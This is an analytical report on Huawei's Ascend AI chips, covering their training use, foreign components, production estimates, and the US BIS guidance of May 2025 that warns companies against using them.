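Post-training is a weaker test than pre-training. It poses the same memory and communication problems, because the whole model has to fit on the chips and every parameter changes, but the team starts with a working model and trains it for far less time. The project's fine-tuning set had about 10,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that is 100 million tokens, compared with 13.2 trillion for Pangu Ultra. A pre-training run lasts weeks or months, so it has many more hardware failures, and small numerical errors have longer to build up. A failed fine-tuning run also takes little computing to repeat.

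*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the AI laboratory of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, used MindSpore to pre-train a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Pangu Ultra was trained on the same number of chips, but each 910C contains two dies.

Like the Pangu Ultra MoE team, the laboratory designed its model to suit the chip, whose vector units are weak relative to its cube units. It compared a 60-layer network with a 45-layer one that had larger experts and used eight of them for each token instead of six. The 45-layer version needed fewer of the small steps between matrix multiplications and trained about 10 per cent faster. The laboratory gained another 16.1 per cent by spreading each layer's parameters over many chips instead of using a pipeline.

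China Telecom released the model as Xing4.1-Preview on 23 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*. It came third of six models in both the programming test and the agent test run by the Chinese organisation SuperCLUE. China Telecom is not neutral about domestic chips, but it has shown that a customer can pre-train a large model on them. DeepSeek's failure is therefore no longer good evidence that Ascend chips are unfit for pre-training, although it may still show how much a team has to adapt to them.

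### Foreign dies and foreign memory

Huawei designed the 910B and 910C in China, but foreign companies made many of their components. Patel and colleagues write that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others found TSMC dies in every sample of the two chips they examined. Huawei had got round its ban by buying about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. By their estimate, TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. The clusters that trained the 2025 Pangu models probably contained TSMC dies too, though SMIC can also make the chips.

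The memory came largely from South Korea. Epoch AI cites a 910C teardown that found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks, mainly from Samsung, before the US restricted sales to China in December 2024. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms together stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

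Some memory may have kept reaching China after the ban, which covered HBM sold separately but not HBM inside a finished low-performance chip. Patel and colleagues believe that companies in Taiwan packaged Samsung's memory with cheap processors, using solder weak enough that Chinese buyers could easily remove the memory. Samsung told Wccftech, a technology site, that it strictly complies with US export rules. That could be true even if its memory reached Huawei, since Samsung could sell to many other Chinese buyers before the ban and does not control every resale.

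### The Ascend 950

Huawei's current generation depends more on Chinese suppliers and is designed around what they can make. Export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones to print fine patterns in several passes. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

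Printing in several passes also creates more chances for defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

Epoch AI puts the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's at about 400. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger dies and 45 per cent of the smaller ones would work. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer. Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more working ones from each wafer.

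The smaller dies limit the chip's speed. In a September keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave the 950 a peak of one petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and two with 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed is about half that of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The 910C was faster on paper, since the results of Zuo and colleagues imply about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit integers. But the 950 supports low-precision floating-point formats, has stronger vector units and has links 2.5 times as fast.

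Huawei makes two versions of the 950 with different memory. The 950PR is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, which need a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth. The 950DT is for training and for generating answers, and its memory delivers four terabytes per second. Huawei describes both kinds of memory as its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. It cites the 950PR's bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes per second and a purported photograph that shows the memory too far from the processors for HBM.

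Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT with 4-bit numbers. The 950DT compares better on memory bandwidth per dollar, which is the same for both chips if a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text.

Huawei again relies on using more chips to close the gap with Nvidia. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is to link up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said that it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times its computing power. The 144 in Nvidia's name refers to dies, and by those figures each die is about 8.5 times as fast as a 950DT. Each Nvidia package holds two dies, so a package is about 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

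The larger Atlas 950 also lacks an advantage of CloudMatrix 384, whose chips can all communicate at full speed at once. According to Epoch AI, the Atlas 950 groups chips into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and traffic between distant chips shares links that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this affects performance.

In September 2026 Huawei's Wang Tao said that communication takes more than 40 per cent of training time in clusters of conventional servers, and that supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised MFU by a factor of 2.75 in a simulated 100,000-chip cluster (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). If communication took exactly 40 per cent, removing all of it would raise MFU by a factor of only 1.67. Either the simulated conventional cluster lost much more than 40 per cent of its time to communication, or the supernodes helped in some other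 way.

Huawei's leaders gave different accounts of the 950 that month. Wang said that 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale. According to 母, Xu told journalists that 950PR volumes were still fairly small, that 950DT supernodes were in testing and that volume supply should begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. Wang may have meant systems with the 950PR. Xu also said that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. A demonstration system planned for an October conference in Jinan had 1,024 chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

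### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, against 4.5 million for Nvidia. Stockpiled TSMC dies may explain part of the difference, if Kessler counted only what Chinese factories could produce. Huawei's figures support the higher estimate. Wang said Huawei had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C supernodes by September 2026. At 384 chips each, that would be more than 384,000 chips, not counting any sold in smaller systems.

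For 2026 Epoch AI has a median estimate of 1.5 million units, in line with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. It worked this out from the memory available:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese non-HBM memory |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
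| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

So about a third of the year's chips would still depend on foreign memory. Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output equals 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, though Epoch AI says it could be as high as 6 per cent.

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be optimistic. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT was a year away from producing HBM in reasonable volume. In late November 2026, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had yet reached volume production and that Huawei had not named its supplier. CXMT's HBM capacity was projected to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. But Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become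 part of a finished Ascend, so much of the new capacity will not add to chip output until 2027.

Xu responds to doubts about Ascend by saying that customers want more chips than Huawei can supply. He told journalists that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect, and urged Huawei's suppliers to expand faster. Strong demand supports Huawei's case, but US controls limit what Nvidia may sell in China, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

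The HBM shortage is also the sceptics' main argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Huawei can partly avoid the shortage by using other memory, as it does in the 950PR, but that memory has less bandwidth. Huawei has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027. It plans to give the 960 twice as much memory as the 950, so each chip will need more HBM, the component that is hardest to get.

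## What did the US warning of May 2025 say, and whom does it affect?

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies in the United States and abroad that using Huawei's chips could break US law. Until then, US controls had restricted what Huawei could buy or have made, rather than the use of its chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains the reasoning.

General Prohibition 10 (GP10) of the EAR bars anyone from dealing with an item that the EAR covers while knowing that someone has broken the regulations, or is about to, in connection with that item. Dealing includes buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using and servicing. Much like under a law against handling stolen goods, a later holder can be liable because of what someone else did earlier.

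### From the factory to the user

The guidance concerns chips in category 3A090, the EAR's classification for advanced AI chips, when the company that designed or made them is Chinese or has a Chinese parent. BIS's argument has four steps:

1. The EAR probably covers the chip, because its designers used American software or the factory used equipment based on American technology. This is the foreign direct product rule at work.
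2. Two transfers therefore probably needed a BIS licence: sending the design files to the factory, and sending the finished chips back to the designer or seller. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, would also have required one.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, someone probably broke the rules in making the chip.
4. GP10 then applies to anyone who knows this and deals with the chip anyway.

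The last step depends on what counts as knowing. Under the EAR, it is enough to be aware that a violation is highly probable, as Lichtenbaum explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, once ran export administration at the Commerce Department. By announcing that a violation was highly probable, BIS made it difficult for any company to claim it did not know.

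BIS named the Ascend 910B, the 910C and the 910D, a planned successor. It called the list illustrative, so other chips can fall under the same presumption. The newer Ascend 950 almost certainly does, because its 8-bit speed gives it a score of 8,000 on the measure BIS introduced in 2022, and 4,800 is enough for a data-centre chip to qualify.

Possible penalties include imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges. BIS advises anyone who wants to use such a chip to first confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both transfers. It exempts only parties that obtain a chip solely to analyse or test what it can do, for example by taking it apart.

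The presumption is strongest for Ascend chips with the TSMC dies that Huawei bought through Sophgo. For chips made in Chinese factories, it rests on the American technology in those factories and in the design software, so it will weaken if Huawei and its suppliers replace that technology in both.

### The announcement that BIS rewrote

BIS first announced the guidance in a press release stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). The later version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), omits that sentence and refers only to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

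BIS changed the text, although the later version still carries the date 13 May. The Japan Times reported that the phrase "anywhere in the world" had been removed, and *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a client notice from the law firm Akin Gump, includes a note dated 16 May that directs readers to an updated release.

The change brought the announcement into line with the guidance, in which BIS says that using the chips "risks violating" the controls. It also limited the warning to specific Ascend chips, which matters because Huawei sells small ones that fall far below the 3A090 threshold. The warning still has no geographic limit, since BIS addresses the guidance to companies in the United States and abroad.

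### How much force does it have?

The BIS guidance added a public presumption about how US export rules apply to Chinese chips. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that BIS had granted the licences. The guidance did not create a new prohibition, because GP10, the 3A090 category and the foreign direct product rule already existed, and a company could have broken GP10 with a 910C before May 2025.

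Law firms nevertheless told their clients to treat it much like a ban. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), Crowell & Moring described the guidance as amounting to a prohibition for Americans and foreigners alike, and warned that the presumption would be hard to overcome in practice. The usual licence exceptions don't help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver. Freshfields compared the guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to a single company to tell it that a product needs a licence, though this guidance in effect went to the whole industry.

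Lichtenbaum traces the method to 2022. Before then, GP10 had mainly affected companies that discovered and reported their own illegal exports and needed permission to keep dealing with the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of the controls, so that anyone who serviced one did so knowingly. The chip guidance covers every 910B and 910C without evidence about any individual chip, whereas BIS had identified each aircraft and what it had done.

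BIS officials then interpreted GP10 broadly in meetings with industry groups. According to Lichtenbaum, they said they would apply it to a company that supplies any component for a server containing such a chip, even if another company builds the server. They would also treat updating software that supports the chip as servicing it. On that view, developers who maintain Ascend support in an open-source program such as vLLM might have reason to worry. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis unclear, because a company that sells a server part is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip. He has called on BIS to put its interpretation and reasoning in writing.

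In the same press release, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing advanced chip exports worldwide. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this promise was itself a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The decision did not address whether the Ascend guidance is also a rule.

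### Pangu, rented Ascends and downloaded weights

BIS makes no exception for use inside China, so by its reasoning Huawei risks breaking GP10 whenever it trains a Pangu model on 910Bs. But the guidance changes little for Huawei, which designed the chips and so already knew whether it had the licences. Huawei was also on the Entity List before the guidance, and US officials have no power to inspect or close a data centre in China. Another Chinese company that trains on Ascend may have more to lose if it does business in the United States. The first large Pangu model, PanGu-α, is probably unaffected, because Huawei trained it on the original Ascend 910, which TSMC could lawfully ship until September 2020.

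The guidance matters more to a data centre in a third country. If an operator bought 910Cs to rent out, GP10 would cover its buying, storing and servicing of the chips, as well as its bank's financing of them. The operator may well depend on American processors or software for the rest of its business, so losing access to US exports is a serious threat.

The guidance is less clear about the operator's customers, because BIS does not say whether someone who rents time on a chip over the internet "uses" it. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests that they do, as does the officials' broad interpretation. However, BIS did not mention cloud providers in the Ascend guidance, although it discussed them in a policy statement on American chips issued the same day.

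A foreign firm that downloads openPangu's weights and runs them on Nvidia chips appears to be outside the guidance. GP10 applies to the item involved in the violation, which is the chip, and the weights are not part of the chip. BIS does not mention models trained on Ascend. If it treated running such a model as using the chip, it would have to treat using any result computed on an Ascend the same way, and it has not claimed that.

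The policy statement on American chips is more likely to cause trouble, but not for an ordinary business. Crowell & Moring explain that it concerns training AI models for Chinese companies when someone knows that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions risk, says it also covers running models, with the same link to military or weapons use. A foreign company that runs openPangu to answer its own customers' questions would fit neither description. If the company followed Huawei's installation guide and ran the model on 910Bs or 910Cs instead of American chips, GP10 would be a direct concern.

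### China's response, and whether the warning works

China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the guidance on 15 May 2025 as "unilateral bullying" and demanded that the US correct it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. Four days later the ministry said that the announcement's new wording had not changed the substance of the restrictions, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The Chinese government also accused the Trump administration of undermining the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva.

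Besides protesting, China invoked its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Freshfields reports that it threatened legal consequences for anyone who carries out the US measures or helps to do so. A multinational could therefore face American penalties for servicing an Ascend server and Chinese penalties for refusing. The wider conflict has continued. On 30 November 2026, the US government warned American companies in China that Beijing's recent moves had made complying with US law increasingly risky, according to Scripps News' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026).

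Lichtenbaum says BIS aims to deter companies from using Chinese chips in place of American ones. The opposing argument is that restrictions encourage the competitor they are meant to hold back. Jon Peddie Research's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that excessive controls help companies such as Huawei. However, he was welcoming the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, not discussing the Ascend guidance.

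Malaysia offers some evidence on whether the warning deters foreign buyers. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei hardware for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Deccan Chronicle. It was considering the 910C, a chip BIS had named in its warning. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, adds that no foreign government had previously chosen Chinese AI chips openly over American ones.

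The warning may be why there was no such customer for sixteen months. But Huawei could not meet demand in China during that time and may have had few chips to export. Foreign buyers also had reason to hesitate because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Malaysia's interest shows that the legal risk does not rule out Ascend for everyone.

The guidance probably matters less for China's self-reliance than the limits on Nvidia's sales. It gives Chinese companies no additional reason to buy Ascend chips, and it gives those with foreign business a reason not to. It may still strengthen the political case in China for removing American technology from chip production, because the presumption depends on that technology.

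### The position in December 2026

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which is the legal basis for the Ascend guidance.

BIS is not publicly known to have punished anyone for using an Ascend chip. *The U.S. Trade Sanctions Are Harming Everyone Else Except Huawei* (Sohail, 2026) reports that a foreign company received a multi-million-dollar fine under the US trade sanctions in June 2026, but for supplying parts. No contested case has tested the officials' broad interpretation of GP10.

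Huawei has started selling Ascend computing abroad. In June it was considering Latin America as a market, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). On 30 November it opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, two months after the Chinese launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Demand is high in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, according to IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), and Eric Xu attributes the interest to customers wanting more than one supplier.

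Some of the hardware for foreign customers is in China. Earlier in November, Huawei and several Chinese partners opened a cluster of 950DT chips in a southern coastal city for 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Foreign customers of such a cluster do not have to buy, import or maintain any chips, so their exposure to GP10 depends largely on whether renting a chip counts as using it, which is unsettled.

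A new US rule may also increase demand for Ascend within China. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best processors had been able to rent them abroad. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know that the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with a significant amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

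Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million, in the same units as the 4,800 limit for a single chip. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, or 300 of the Blackwell chips in an NVL72. Huawei and China Telecom used far more processors than that, in the thousands, to pre-train their large models. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

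A Chinese developer that loses its rented Nvidia chips can apply for a licence, stay below the threshold, make do with the Nvidia chips already in China or switch to Ascend. Switching will be difficult while Huawei has too few chips for its existing customers, and every Ascend 950 it reserves for foreign clients leaves fewer for Chinese ones.

The November rule may also undermine the May 2025 guidance outside China. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Malaysia's government therefore needs a US licence to obtain Nvidia chips for its national project, which makes Huawei's offer more attractive despite the risk under GP10.
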